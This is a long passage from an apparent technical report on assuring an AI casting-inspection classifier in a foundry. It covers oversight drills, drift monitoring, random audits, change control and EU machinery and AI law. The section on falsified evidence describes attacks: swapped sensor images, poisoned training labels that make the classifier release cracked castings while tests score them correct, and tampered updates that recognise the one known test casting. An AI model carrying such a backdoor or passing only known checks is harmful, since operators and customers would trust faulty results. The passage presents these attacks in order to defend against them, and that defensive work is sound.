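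An independent check therefore requires a different person, who should not see the first decision, and preferably a different measurement. At the casting line, a colleague could provide both by X-raying a sample of the approved castings. A second look at the same photograph by the same inspector is not an independent check.

### Which remedies help

Reducing the number of alarms has the most direct support, since it was the only tool that reduced errors during the alarm flood in Amazu and colleagues' experiment. It also doesn't require operators to behave differently. A plant can count alarms per ten minutes from its existing records, then start with the few alarms that go off most often.

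Drills are necessary because they test all five conditions for a takeover at once. A drill on the casting line should start unannounced, with someone unplugging a camera, and it should sometimes take place at night, when fewer people are available to help.

Periods of manual work address Bainbridge's problem. If the inspector judged every casting in one shift out of 20, that shift would cost about €3,100 instead of €1,340, which adds a modest €88 per shift when averaged over all 20. The classifier could keep running in shadow operation during the manual shift, and X-raying the castings on which it and the inspector disagree would catch some of the inspector's misses before shipment. The amount of practice needed depends on the task and the person, so the foundry can begin with one shift in 20 and adjust the interval if the inspector's miss rate rises in blind trials.

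Seeded test cases extend the blind trials to how the inspector uses the software's advice. The foundry attaches a wrong "good" verdict to a casting with a known crack and records whether the inspector accepts it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* similarly treats the quality of oversight as measurable from behaviour. As with the drills, 29 of these tests without a failure would support a failure-rate limit of one in ten. In a process plant, engineers should run the tests in a simulator or block the seeded setpoint before it reaches a valve. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also suggests auditing a sample of cases where the person agreed with the software, and requiring a written reason for agreement as well as disagreement. Written reasons take time, though, and an inspector with 200 castings to judge may soon start copying the same sentence.

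Of the protections against wrong advice, explanations have the weakest evidence. *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload* (Apak, 2026) compared warnings with and without explanations in a simulation of a press line. With explanations, operators' trust was steadier and they understood the situation better. But only three operators took part, and Apak notes that the differences are not statistically validated.

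Another approach is to give the operator evidence instead of a recommendation. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe GridOptions, a power-grid control room tool that presents evidence for and against several possible actions. This should make it harder to accept an answer without thinking, and the results of *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* are consistent with this. Evidence also takes longer to read, so it suits a grid operator who plans ahead better than someone with 20 seconds per casting. Before relying on either kind of display, a plant should mix in some wrong advice with convincing explanations and count how often its own operators accept it.

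## Does the evidence still hold after the system changes?

The fifth sub-claim in the foundry's case is that the evidence stays valid. A test result applies to the castings, camera and software as they were on the day of the test, and all three change. *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI* (Pfab and Rothering, 2025) found that a good result can stop holding almost immediately. Pfab and Rothering trained models for a circuit-board line where a person rechecks everything the inspection machine flags, and most of the flags are false. The models had to remove at least 40% of the false flags while letting through at most 1% of the real defects.

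Two types of model met both targets on average when the test data came from the same period as the training data. On later production data, they let through 5% to 15% of the defects, from the first interval onward. Changes in production may not explain the whole difference, because some training runs had probably missed the target in the original test too.

### What each change invalidates

Drift is a change in the process or its data, after validation, that can make the software's decisions worse. It is often gradual. *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026) gives the example of a factory that inspects magnetic tiles, where ageing sensors, seasonal light and new batches of material slowly change what a normal tile looks like. New yarn lots and dye batches have the same effect in a carpet plant, according to *Data Collection for Training Quality-Control AI in Carpet Manufacturing*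 (2026).

Most changes invalidate only part of the evidence, so the foundry doesn't have to start again each time.

| Change | Evidence that may no longer hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Worn mould | The 2% share of defects; the classifier's miss rate, if cracks look different | Checks of released castings; a test on the new cracks |
| New metal supplier | Calibration and both deciders' miss rates, if the surface looks different | Classifier tests and blind trials of the inspector on the new metal |
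| New product variant | Nearly everything about both deciders, for that variant | The whole series of tests, including shadow operation |
| Retrained classifier | Its miss rate, calibration and deferral thresholds, and its overlap with the inspector's errors | The classifier tests; blind trials on castings the new version finds doubtful |
| Update to camera or PLC software | The fallback tests; the classifier's results, if the camera now processes images differently | Fault drills; new photographs of reference castings |

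It is hard to predict how much a change in imaging conditions will degrade a defect detector. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) measured how often detectors gave a defective item a higher score than a good one; guessing would give 50%. One detector fell from 90.7% to 48.6% when the researchers added noise, blur and other artificial distortions to the images. On a different set of images, with real changes in lighting, background and camera angle, the same detector fell only from 80.7% to 77.0%.

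### Watching inputs, outputs and outcomes

A foundry can look for drift in the photographs, in the classifier's decisions, or in what it later learns about the castings. Photographs are available immediately, and a detector can compare their brightness or other features with those of a reference set. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) tested five such detectors over 30 simulated days with no change. The population stability index, a common measure that compares two histograms, raised a false alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on about 12 days with 150, and on almost none with 250 or more. The foundry could therefore use this index once a shift, on 1,000 photographs, but hourly checks on 125 photographs would raise too many false alarms.

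Another method, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, gave a false alarm on less than one day in 30 and detected large shifts on up to 90% of the days. Singh used census data, so the rates may differ for photographs. Singh also claims that stricter thresholds greatly reduced false alarms, but the number is the same with and without them in the paper's detailed results.

Input detectors cannot pick up a change in the correct answer. If the customer starts rejecting pores it used to accept, the photographs still look the same. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) calls this concept drift, a change in the relationship between the input and the correct answer.

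The classifier's decisions are just as easy to monitor. On an average shift, it holds 15 of the 1,000 castings without review, a share p̄ of 0.015. Critical Manufacturing's *Fraction Defective (p)*, a software company's guide to control charts, gives the standard deviation of such a share as

s = √(p̄(1 − p̄) / n) = √(0.015 × 0.985 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0038

and sets the control limits at p̄ ± 3s, here 0.35% and 2.65%. The foundry should therefore investigate any shift with fewer than 4 or more than 26 holds. If nothing has changed, this happens about once in 300 shifts. (The formula assumes that defects occur independently. Because they often come in groups, the foundry should set wider limits, based on how much its own shifts vary.)

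If a furnace problem doubled defects, the classifier would hold about 26 castings a shift, and the chart would raise an alarm on nearly half of all shifts. The chart would be much slower to detect a more dangerous change. Suppose a worn mould causes a new kind of crack that the classifier scores as clearly good, and this crack replaces half of the 11 defects it normally holds each shift. The classifier would then hold only 9.5 castings a shift, and the extra missed defects would cost €2,750, but the chart would raise an alarm only about once in 70 shifts.

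A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart detects such a change sooner by adding up small deviations. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) gives the formula for increases. For a fall in the number of holds x, it becomes

U = max(0, previous U + 15 − x − 2.75)

where 2.75 is half the change that the foundry wants to detect. With an alarm at U > 15, the chart would take about six shifts on average to detect the worn mould. But if the new cracks came on top of the usual ones instead of replacing them, the number of holds would stay at 15 and neither chart would react.

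Only outcomes can reliably reveal such a change. If customers' complaints took 40 shifts to reach the foundry, the extra misses would have cost €110,000 by then.

### Why misses disappear from the data

Before the deferral rule, the inspector judged every casting. Under the rule, 785 castings a shift go to the customer without the inspector seeing them, and on average one of them is defective. The foundry's records then include only the defects in castings that the classifier held or passed to the inspector. A miss rate calculated from those records would be zero, however many defective castings the classifier released.

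Retraining on these records makes the problem worse. The new kind of crack never appears in the data as a defect, so the next version cannot learn to detect it. If the foundry labels unexamined castings as good, the next version learns to release castings with this crack.

*Detecting Manufacturing Defects in PCBs via Data-Centric Machine Learning* (2023) describes a circuit-board line where a person checks only the solder joints that a machine has flagged, and a second person examines only those that the first has called bad. Pfab and Rothering point out that the software saves money because people stop producing the labels that monitoring needs. Collecting more records of the same kind doesn't help. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) proves, for systems that select candidates from a large collection, that labels for the selected items cannot be used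 to certify anything about what the selection missed.

### Random audits of released castings

The remedy is for the inspector to examine a random sample of the castings that the classifier would release. If the sample is 10%, or about 78 castings a shift, the reviews cost €157 and the inspector's false alarms cost €8, while catching defects before shipment saves €45 on average. The audit therefore adds about €120 to the €1,340 cost of a shift.

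The inspector sees a tenth of the defects in this group and catches 90% of those, so each defect found represents about 11. If the audit finds five in 50 shifts, the best estimate is 1.1 defects a shift, but the true average could be from 0.4 to 2.6. The audit is therefore too small to prove that the line meets its limit of two escapes. It would still expose the worn mould, because the inspector would find about six defects in ten shifts instead of one. If inspectors tend to miss the new cracks too, the foundry needs to X-ray some of the audited castings.

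CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, uses such an audit to inspect silicon sensors. *Automated visual inspection of CMS HGCAL silicon sensor surface* (Grönroos, Pierini and Chernyavskaya, 2023) reports that the inspector sees every image the software flags, plus 10% of those it considers normal. The team expected that an inspector who saw only flagged images would tend to approve all the flags. When people labelled all 5,030 images from 15 sensors, they found that the software had missed 12 flawed images, or 2.5% of the flawed ones. Two of the 12 showed new kinds of flaw. A 10% audit would have found about one of the 12.

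Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, use spot checks to adjust the deferral rule itself. An expert reviews every decision with a confidence score below a threshold and a random share γ of the rest. Each error found in a spot check counts 1/γ times, to represent the errors nobody saw, and raises the threshold. An error found below the threshold lowers it slightly. The share of errors that escape review then approaches a chosen target α:

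|escaped share − α| ≤ (1/η + 1/γ) / n

Here η is the step size of the adjustments and n is the expected number of errors. The guarantee does not require calibrated scores or a stable process, so it still holds after drift. But it is weak when errors are rare, as Gibbs and colleagues acknowledge. With 10% spot checks, the right-hand side stays above one percentage point until the software has made 1,000 errors. If the classifier proposed to release all 985 castings that it does not hold, about nine proposals a shift would be wrong, and 1,000 errors would take more than 110 shifts. The guarantee also assumes that the expert corrects every error, but the foundry's inspector does not.

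### Change control

Change control means recording every change to the system, deciding which evidence it affects and repeating the tests that produced that evidence. The foundry needs a version number for everything that influences a decision, including the classifier, its training data, the deferral thresholds and the camera settings. Otherwise, nobody can tell which test results apply to the system now running.

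A classifier can get worse at its old task when it is retrained on a new one, which *On-Device Continual Learning for Unsupervised Visual Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Manufacturing* (2025) calls catastrophic forgetting. *InCLAD* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether detectors still find defects on earlier components after learning new components, found that the results depend on the order of the tasks as well as on the detector. The foundry should therefore keep a retest set of defective castings for each product and defect type, and compare the old and new versions casting by casting. Comparing only totals could hide a serious loss, because both versions might miss five of 103 defects even if the new one misses five pores that the old one caught. The foundry should also add new castings to the set periodically, because the set becomes less useful with repeated use.

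A new version should then return to shadow operation. If the product is unchanged, the old version can keep making decisions during the trial, which therefore costs little. The evidence for the old version doesn't cover a new product variant, so in that case the inspector has to judge every casting. That costs €1,760 more per shift, or €8,800 over the five shifts the line takes to produce about 100 defects.

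Rollback, the return to an earlier version, requires restoring the old thresholds and settings as well as the old classifier. Engineers should practise it before they need it. Rollback does not correct for a change in the castings, because an older version may be even less suited to the new metal.

For each casting, a decision log should record:

- the casting's number, the time and the photograph
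- the versions of the classifier and the thresholds, and the score
- whether the classifier, a named inspector or the fallback decided, and which rule gave them the decision
- the verdict, the actual position of the gate and any later audit result or complaint

*DVQI* (2023), an inspection system for electronics, lets engineers search past inspections by serial number, work order and AI model, and lets operators record whether the model was right. With a log like this, if the foundry learns that the lens was oily for two hours, it can recall the roughly 200 castings that the classifier released in that time instead of all 785 from the shift.

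The plant can also enforce permissions automatically. *Towards trustworthy Cyber-physical Production Systems* (Beregi, Pedone and Preuveneers, 2021) proposes a separate program that checks each action of a software agent against rules the manufacturer can edit, and records how the agent uses its autonomy. The paper tests the idea in a simulation of hand-tool production. At the casting line, a similar rule could make the PLC ignore release commands from any classifier version without a current approval.

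### When someone falsifies the evidence

Drift makes evidence out of date, but so can an attacker, who may also try to avoid triggering the monitors. Zahid and colleagues report that attacks on production systems include data tampering and spoofing (pretending to be a genuine device). Updating a plant creates further openings for attack, because each new component changes the architecture and a wrongly configured one can expose the network.

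An attacker can manipulate sensor data, for example by replacing photographs of cracked castings with photographs of good ones. The classifier's measured accuracy stays the same, but its results no longer describe the castings on the line. A physical check, such as an X-ray of a few released castings, can reveal the manipulation if its results don't travel over the same network as the photographs.

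Poisoned training data can corrupt the test as well as the classifier. Suppose someone relabels photographs of one kind of crack as good before the developers divide them into training and test sets. The classifier learns to release castings with these cracks, and the test counts each release as correct. *From Data Quality to Data Trustworthiness in AI-Driven Software-Intensive Embedded Systems* warns that a runtime monitor with the same corrupted baseline may also miss the problem. Only three of the 27 studies it reviews deal with the integrity of training data or model updates. Records of where data came from help trace tampering, but they cannot prove that the original values were right. The foundry therefore needs reference castings whose condition it has established by cutting or X-ray and whose labels the developers cannot edit.

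A compromised update replaces the software that passed the tests. *Trustworthiness in Digital Twin Systems* (Lam, van Moorsel and Pourmirza, 2026) lists malicious updates, version mismatches and tampering by insiders among the threats to digital twins. A digital signature lets the line's computer reject a file that was altered after the developer signed it. It doesn't help if an attacker changed the file before it was signed, so the foundry should also retest the installed copy. The casting with a known crack that goes through the line each shift offers some protection, but an attacker who knows about it could make the software recognise that one casting. Using a different cracked casting each time makes this harder.

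### Periodic or continuous revalidation

The foundry could repeat its main tests on a fixed schedule, such as every 100 shifts. This is simple, and an outsider can run the tests. But a sudden change would go unnoticed for 50 shifts on average, which would cost about €137,500 for the worn mould.

The alternative is an assurance case that the foundry updates continuously. Each claim refers to particular software versions and current measurements, and is no longer supported when a version changes or a measurement crosses its limit. The classifier then may not release castings until there is new evidence. *From Data Quality to Data Trustworthiness in AI-Driven Software-Intensive Embedded Systems* similarly recommends updating the evidence after incidents, corrections and retraining, but none of the studies it reviews connects all the necessary steps.

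Updating the evidence continuously is safer than letting the classifier retrain itself whenever a drift alarm sounds. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026) tested automatic retraining on a metal 3D-printing process. One alarm sounded without any added disturbance, apparently because the nozzle had risen above the heights that most of the training data covered. Retraining improved the predictions, but the method cannot distinguish a change in the inputs from a change in the correct answers. At the casting line, it might retrain the classifier on photographs blurred by a dirty lens when cleaning the lens would be enough.

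Continuous updates can also hide a slow decline. If each of 20 new versions raised the miss rate by half a percentage point, each might look acceptable compared with the previous version, but the total increase would be ten points. The foundry therefore still needs to test the system periodically against the original limit of one missed defect in ten, with castings not used in any update.

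## What does the law require?

European law places few requirements on software that releases or holds castings and many on software that stops a robot when a person enters its cell, because only the robot's software performs a safety function. This distinction comes from two laws. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, sets health and safety requirements for machines and replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. The AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence from 2024, adds duties for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk.

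### The safety-component test

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended both laws and gave the AI Act a new definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of persons or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The company that provides the software determines its intended purpose. Software that serves only non-safety aspects of quality control, automation, convenience or performance optimisation does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

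| Decision | Safety component? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling: which job runs next | No, the purpose is efficiency | The schedule decides when a machine may move near people |
| Part release: release or hold a casting | No, the purpose is quality control | The castings are brake parts |
| Process setpoint: correct a temperature | Usually no, if separate devices keep the process safe | The software's own limit is the only protection against overheating |
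| Person detection: stop a robot | Yes | A light curtain protects people, and the camera only helps the robot avoid unnecessary stops |

Setpoints are the hardest of the four to classify. Almost any wrong setpoint in a chemical plant could endanger someone if the interlocks and relief valves also failed, and the definition does not specify whether to assume that they work. It makes sense to assume so, because otherwise the exemption for performance optimisation would exempt very little in such a plant. This is another reason to keep learned software separate from the interlocks, as JSR did with its distillation column. It is also unclear how to classify a setpoint if an error could ruin a furnace without hurting anyone, because the definition mentions property but the exception to the exemption mentions only health and safety.

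If the foundry made brake parts, the classifier might well count as a safety component. That alone would not make it high-risk under the AI Act. The product containing it must also need third-party assessment, and the Machinery Regulation doesn't require this for an inspection station with a conveyor and a gate. The foundry would still have to satisfy its customer and the law on vehicle safety.

Scheduling software can also be high-risk under the AI Act's separate list of sensitive uses, which includes allocating tasks to workers according to their individual behaviour and monitoring their performance. Scheduling machines is not one of these uses, but a deferral rule that tracks each inspector's accuracy and sends fewer castings to one who is getting tired arguably falls under both. The duties for these uses apply from 2 December 2027. A foundry could probably avoid them by using the same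 fixed rule for every inspector, but it would then react more slowly when someone's accuracy drops.

### What the Machinery Regulation demands

A manufacturer has to assess a machine's risks, design the machine to meet the legal requirements, document how it meets them, and attach the CE marking. A company that builds a machine for its own use counts as the manufacturer. If the foundry assembles its inspection station from a conveyor, a camera and a gate, it therefore has these duties, including assessing risks such as the gate crushing someone's hand.

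Several requirements in the Machinery Regulation correspond to precautions from earlier sections:

- Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.
- The machine must be able to log interventions and new versions of safety software, and these records must remain available for five years.
- It must also collect evidence of changes to its software, whether legitimate or not.
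- Designers must reduce fatigue and stress as far as possible, for example by avoiding monitoring that requires long concentration.

Machines with "self-evolving" behaviour that can operate with some autonomy must also stay within their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at any time. If software performs a safety function, the machine must be able to record data about its safety-related decisions and keep each record for a year.

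None of these requirements limits how often a person detector may fail. The law defines what the manufacturer must achieve and leaves most of the figures to technical standards.

The Machinery Regulation defines a safety component more narrowly than the AI Act does. The component must perform a safety function, its manufacturer must sell it separately, and its failure must endanger people. The machine must also be able to work without it, or with an ordinary part in its place. A person-detecting camera that a robot maker builds into its own robot can therefore be a safety component under the AI Act but not under the Machinery Regulation, which treats it as part of the robot.

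### Who has to check the machine

For most machines, the manufacturer carries out the conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets the legal requirements. Annex I of the Machinery Regulation lists the exceptions in two parts. Products in Part A always need a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. Manufacturers can assess products in Part B themselves only if they follow harmonised standards (European standards that the EU recognises as a way to comply with a law) or equivalent specifications from the Commission, and these cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise, they also need a notified body. The notified body can examine a sample of the product, approve the manufacturer's whole quality system, or check a single machine.

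The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six categories in Part A. The first four are conventional equipment, such as vehicle servicing lifts. The fifth is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. The sixth is machinery with such systems built in. For this machinery, the notified body has to assess only those systems.

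### Does a fixed model evolve?

The Machinery Regulation does not define "self-evolving". Developers often fix a trained model's parameters before installing it, so it stops learning. On a narrow reading, such a model does not evolve, so Part A covers only software that keeps learning in operation. On a broad reading, Part A also covers fixed models, because their behaviour came from training instead of rules that a programmer wrote.

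Cristal Standards (2025) defends the broad reading in a commentary, arguing that the relevant difference is between learned and programmed behaviour, regardless of when the learning takes place. The commentary has no legal authority, but its reading makes sense for safety because a fixed neural network is just as hard to inspect as one that is still learning. The criteria for putting a category in Part A include a lack of suitable standards and uncertainty about how to assess the risks of new technology, and both apply to fixed models. The narrow reading would also leave Part A with little to cover, since the same law prohibits machines from changing their own rules in ways that could be dangerous.

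The wording better supports the narrow reading. "Evolving" normally describes something that is still changing. The Machinery Regulation also requires manufacturers to consider hazards that may arise during a machine's life from the "intended evolution" of its behaviour, which a fixed model does not have. The regulation's list of safety components has separate entries for software that ensures safety functions and for self-evolving components, so not all safety software is self-evolving. But this does not show which entry a fixed neural network belongs to.

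The practical consequences depend on how the manufacturer sells the software. The table shows who must assess a person detector at a robot cell. Part B is relevant because it includes protective devices that detect people.

| Person detector | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed model, sold separately | Notified body, unless harmonised standards or equivalent specifications cover everything (Part B) | Notified body (Part A) |
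| Fixed model, built into an ordinary industrial robot | The robot's manufacturer | Notified body (Part A) |
| Model that keeps learning in operation | Notified body (Part A) | Notified body (Part A) |

The dispute may make little difference at first for the detector sold separately. The European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) records that the Commission is reviewing about 670 standards and will add restrictions to those that do not cover new requirements, such as those on AI. A manufacturer that cannot find a standard covering its learned software needs a notified body under either reading.

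The dispute over this undefined word matters most for the built-in detector, because it could decide whether a fixed model that protects people has to meet any AI-specific requirements. On the narrow reading, no outsider has to examine the detector. It would then also fall outside the AI Act's high-risk category, which applies only if the product must undergo a third-party assessment. Nor would it have to meet the requirements for high-risk AI that the EU plans to add to the Machinery Regulation.

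Neither reading handles frequent updates well. Suppose a developer retrains a detector every month on new photographs and a technician installs each version. Each version does not change once installed, but the detector's behaviour changes 12 times a year.

### The missing chapter of the guide

The Commission's guide to the Machinery Regulation could settle much of this dispute in practice. An editorial group of public authorities, industry, unions, notified bodies and others is preparing it. In November 2025, a 41-member subgroup was working on AI in safety functions and on software as a safety component, and expected draft texts by 12 January 2026 (Machinery Regulation Editorial Group, 2025). *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (Machinery Regulation Editorial Group, 2026) described a "wide variety of positions", which had led the subgroup's leader to write a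 basic proposal for the others to comment on.

In November 2026, the guide to applying the Machinery Regulation still lacked its part on AI. According to *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a page from IBF Solutions, which sells compliance software, the Commission's expert group approved four chapters on 5 November. They cover tampering and control systems, seats and seat belts, vibration, and overhead power lines. The draft on AI in safety functions did not yet have the editorial group's full approval. The page was last updated on 11 November, ten weeks before the Regulation applies, and still gives the fourth quarter of 2026 as the expected publication date for the whole guide.

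A finished guide would not end the dispute, because the European Commission confirmed that it will not be binding. National representatives warned in a discussion of unclear seat belt rules that courts would ultimately follow the legal text, and the same applies to "self-evolving". Until a court or the legislature decides, a manufacturer of a fixed person detector takes less risk by going to a notified body. If the narrow reading is right, it will have paid for an unnecessary assessment, but if it assesses the detector itself and the broad reading is right, it may have sold a machine without the procedure that the law requires.

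Older certificates remain valid until they expire, according to the European Commission, but manufacturers must still show that the product meets any new AI or cybersecurity requirements that apply to it. A notified body can issue a supplementary certificate that covers only those requirements.

It is also unclear which updates count as a "substantial modification". The term means an unplanned physical or digital change that creates a hazard or increases a risk, and that requires certain new protective measures. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties. Retraining the casting classifier would not qualify, because it does not affect anyone's safety at the station. If a plant retrained a person detector and it began to miss more people, the risk would increase, but it is less clear whether the change would "require" an additional guard or device. In April 2026, the Machinery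 Regulation Editorial Group reported slow progress on explaining "substantial modification" too.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

Under the original AI Act, manufacturers of machines with high-risk AI would have had to follow both that law and the Machinery Regulation. Annex I of the AI Act divides product laws into two sections. The AI Act's duties apply directly to high-risk AI in products covered by the laws in Section A. If a product is covered by a law in Section B, only a few articles of the AI Act apply, and the AI requirements are set through the product's own law. The 2026 amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

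| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendment enters into force |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation applies |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's duties begin for listed uses, such as monitoring workers |
| 2 August 2028 | New AI requirements under the Machinery Regulation must apply by this date; the AI Act's duties begin for high-risk AI in Section A products |

The Commission has to set out the new requirements in a delegated act, a set of rules it adopts under powers given to it by a law. They must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, good training data, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. They must also reflect its rules on quality management, keeping logs, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments,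 have two months to object and can extend this by another two. To be sure of meeting the deadline, the Commission would therefore have to adopt the act by around the start of April 2028.

Until the EU recognises AI standards for machinery, manufacturers may use those it has recognised under the AI Act. Authorities will then presume that the system meets the corresponding requirements of the Machinery Regulation. This helps companies prepare, but it has limited legal value before the delegated act because most of those requirements do not exist yet. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (August 2026), from a French organisation that follows occupational safety in Europe, still described the delegated act as a future step and concluded that the reform's effect will depend on the act's contents.

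The AI Act still applies to some factories after the move, because pressure equipment remains in Section A. A chemical company that buys machine-learning software to protect a pressure vessel may have to deal with the AI Act for the vessel and the Machinery Regulation for the robot next to it.

### One assessment, or less protection?

Industry supports the change, arguing that manufacturers should not have to prove the same thing twice. EUROGIP gives the example of a manufacturer that would have to assess a safety component under the AI Act and then the complete machine, including the same component, under the Machinery Regulation. The two laws also define safety components differently, which creates work even for companies that want to comply. According to the amendment, late standards and slow preparation by national authorities made compliance more burdensome than expected.

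The duplication was probably smaller than claimed, because for Section A products the AI Act already makes its requirements part of the product's existing conformity assessment and lets manufacturers combine the two sets of risk and quality management. The move's clearer benefit is that machine builders will find the requirements in one law, which the Commission can adapt to machines.

Trade unions argue that workers lose protection. The technical requirements only weakly support this argument, because the delegated act must ensure a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. The loss of employers' duties is a stronger reason for concern. Article 26 of the AI Act requires companies that use high-risk AI to have competent people oversee it, and to inform workers and their representatives before introducing it in a workplace. This article no longer applies to high-risk AI in machinery,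 and the delegated act does not have to reflect it. The Commission could hardly add such duties anyway, since the Machinery Regulation mainly deals with how manufacturers design and build machines.

Workers keep some of these rights, because general EU workplace safety law already requires employers to inform and consult them about risks. But that law was not written for learned software, and it does not specifically require someone to oversee a person detector and recognise when it is failing. The EU could add this requirement to workplace law without restoring a second assessment of the machine.

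The unions' concern about timing is also partly justified. The AI Act's duties for high-risk AI in products were due to apply from 2 August 2027, and the amendment delayed them by a year. Moving machinery to Section B adds no further delay if the delegated act arrives on time. If it is late, the amendment does not restore the AI Act's duties in the meantime, but the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements would still apply, including its limits on self-evolving systems.

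### Outside the European Union

The UK Government's *Machinery safety legislation call for evidence* says the government is considering the EU's reforms, including the requirements for self-evolving machines. The United States puts more of the responsibility on employers. Federal law requires them to guard dangerous machines and keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards, but it does not generally require an independent body to assess a machine before sale. Japan's rules on industrial robots also focus on the employer, who must put up a fence or take an equivalent measure if contact with a moving robot could endanger a worker. Since 2013, employers have been able to do without the fence if a risk assessment shows no such danger.

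An American or Japanese plant that wants to rely on a learned person detector therefore cannot assume that a notified body has examined it. The plant has to obtain the supplier's test evidence and judge whether that evidence applies to its own robots, lighting and workers.

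## What does a certificate show?

A certificate covers only the requirements that an assessor checked, so its value depends on those requirements. A supplier could truthfully advertise a classifier that inspects castings as "certified" even if nobody had counted the defects it missed. The certificate might show only that the camera passed an electrical safety test, that the company manages its AI projects in an orderly way, or that one of its engineers passed an examination.

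| Certificate for | What the assessor examines | What remains open at the casting line |
|---|---|---|
| A product | Design documents, the risk assessment, and tests of a sample or of the machine itself | Whether the test conditions match the foundry's castings and lighting |
| A component | Failure data and development records for one part, within stated limits of use | Whether the foundry has connected it correctly to the other parts |
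| A management system | Procedures, interviews and a sample of records | Whether any particular decision is correct |
| A person | Training, experience and examination results | How many defects the person misses at the end of a long session |

Component certificates are common in safety engineering. According to *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), an introduction by the consultancy Gofore, manufacturers can reuse parts developed under that standard in many industries, and organisations such as the TÜV testing companies often assess them. But a certified light curtain gives little protection if someone mounts it so close to the robot that a person can reach the arm before it stops. Gofore also notes that IEC 61508 is not harmonised under any EU directive, so following it does not by itself show that a machine meets the law.

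### How the standards grade safety functions

IEC 61508, the general standard for safety functions that depend on electronics or software, grades them by safety integrity level, from SIL 1 to SIL 4. ISO 13849-1, a standard for machinery, uses five performance levels (PL), from a to e. Both standards grade the whole function, from the sensor to the switch that cuts the power, by how often it may fail dangerously.

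| Average time between dangerous failures | SIL | PL |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 100,000 hours | none | a |
| 100,000 to 333,000 hours | 1 | b |
| 333,000 to 1 million hours | 1 | c |
| 1 to 10 million hours | 2 | d |
| 10 to 100 million hours | 3 | e |
| 100 million to 1 billion hours | 4 | none |

These bands apply to functions that a plant needs often. For a function needed at most once a year, IEC 61508 instead limits the share of demands on which the function fails, from one in ten for SIL 1 to one in 10,000 for SIL 4.

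Engineers determine the performance level from four properties, which Ding and colleagues illustrate with a Siemens emergency stop. The first is the category, which describes how much redundancy the design has. The other three are the average time until a part fails dangerously, the share of dangerous failures that the system detects by itself, and the protection against failures with a shared cause. In the Siemens example, the system detects at least 99% of dangerous failures. The stop button contributes about 0.9 dangerous failures per billion hours, the safety PLC with its input and output modules 5.0, and the contactors about 1.45. The total is about 7.4, well below the PL e limit of 100.

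Nobody ran an emergency stop for 100 million hours to obtain these figures. Manufacturers switch a batch of contactors on and off until a tenth of them have failed dangerously, and call the number of operations B₁₀D. If a machine operates a contactor n times a year, its average time to a dangerous failure is

MTTF_D = B₁₀D / (0.1 × n).

With a B₁₀D of 1 million operations and 10,000 operations a year, this comes to 1,000 years. Two contactors in series reduce the risk much further, because the machine still stops if one sticks.

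### Why the method fits learned software poorly

A neural network does not wear out, so there is no equivalent of B₁₀D. Running a second copy adds nothing, since both copies make the same mistake on the same photograph. The system also cannot easily detect a wrong answer by itself. A PLC can compare two contacts that should agree, but during operation it has no correct answer to compare with the network's.

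Conventional software, like learned software, doesn't wear out. Its failures come from design mistakes, and IEC 61508 calls them systematic failures. The standard requires specifications, reviews and tests to prevent them, and these become stricter at higher grades. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), explains why this approach is also hard to apply to learned software. Such software gets its behaviour mostly from data rather than a specification, so a reviewer has no complete description to check it against. The report adds that mature safety standards do not cover AI, and that some explicitly forbid it.

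The grades also require far higher reliability than image recognition can usually achieve. If a robot cell needs PL d and a person enters it 50 times in an eight-hour shift, the detector may miss at most one entry in about 6 million, assuming every miss counts as a dangerous failure. Showing this by testing would take almost 19 million entries without a miss. A detector sees each person in many successive frames and needs to recognise them in only some, but this helps only to a limited extent because a worker whose clothes blend into the background may be hard to see in all of them.

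### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 proposes sorting AI in two ways. One is by usage level, which describes how closely the AI is involved in safety. The table gives examples of the levels, using systems from earlier sections and a few invented ones.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside a safety-related system and can make decisions automatically | A person detector stops a robot |
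| A2 | Works inside a safety-related system but cannot make decisions automatically | Software diagnoses faults in a robot's brakes |
| B1 | Helps only to develop a function that can make decisions automatically | A language model writes code for a safety PLC |
| B2 | Helps only to develop a function that cannot | A language model writes code that displays brake faults to a technician |
| C | Is not part of a safety function but can affect it indirectly | Learned software runs a distillation column, and its errors trigger the interlocks |
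| D | Is not part of a safety function and cannot affect it | The casting classifier, if the gate's safety guard is separate |

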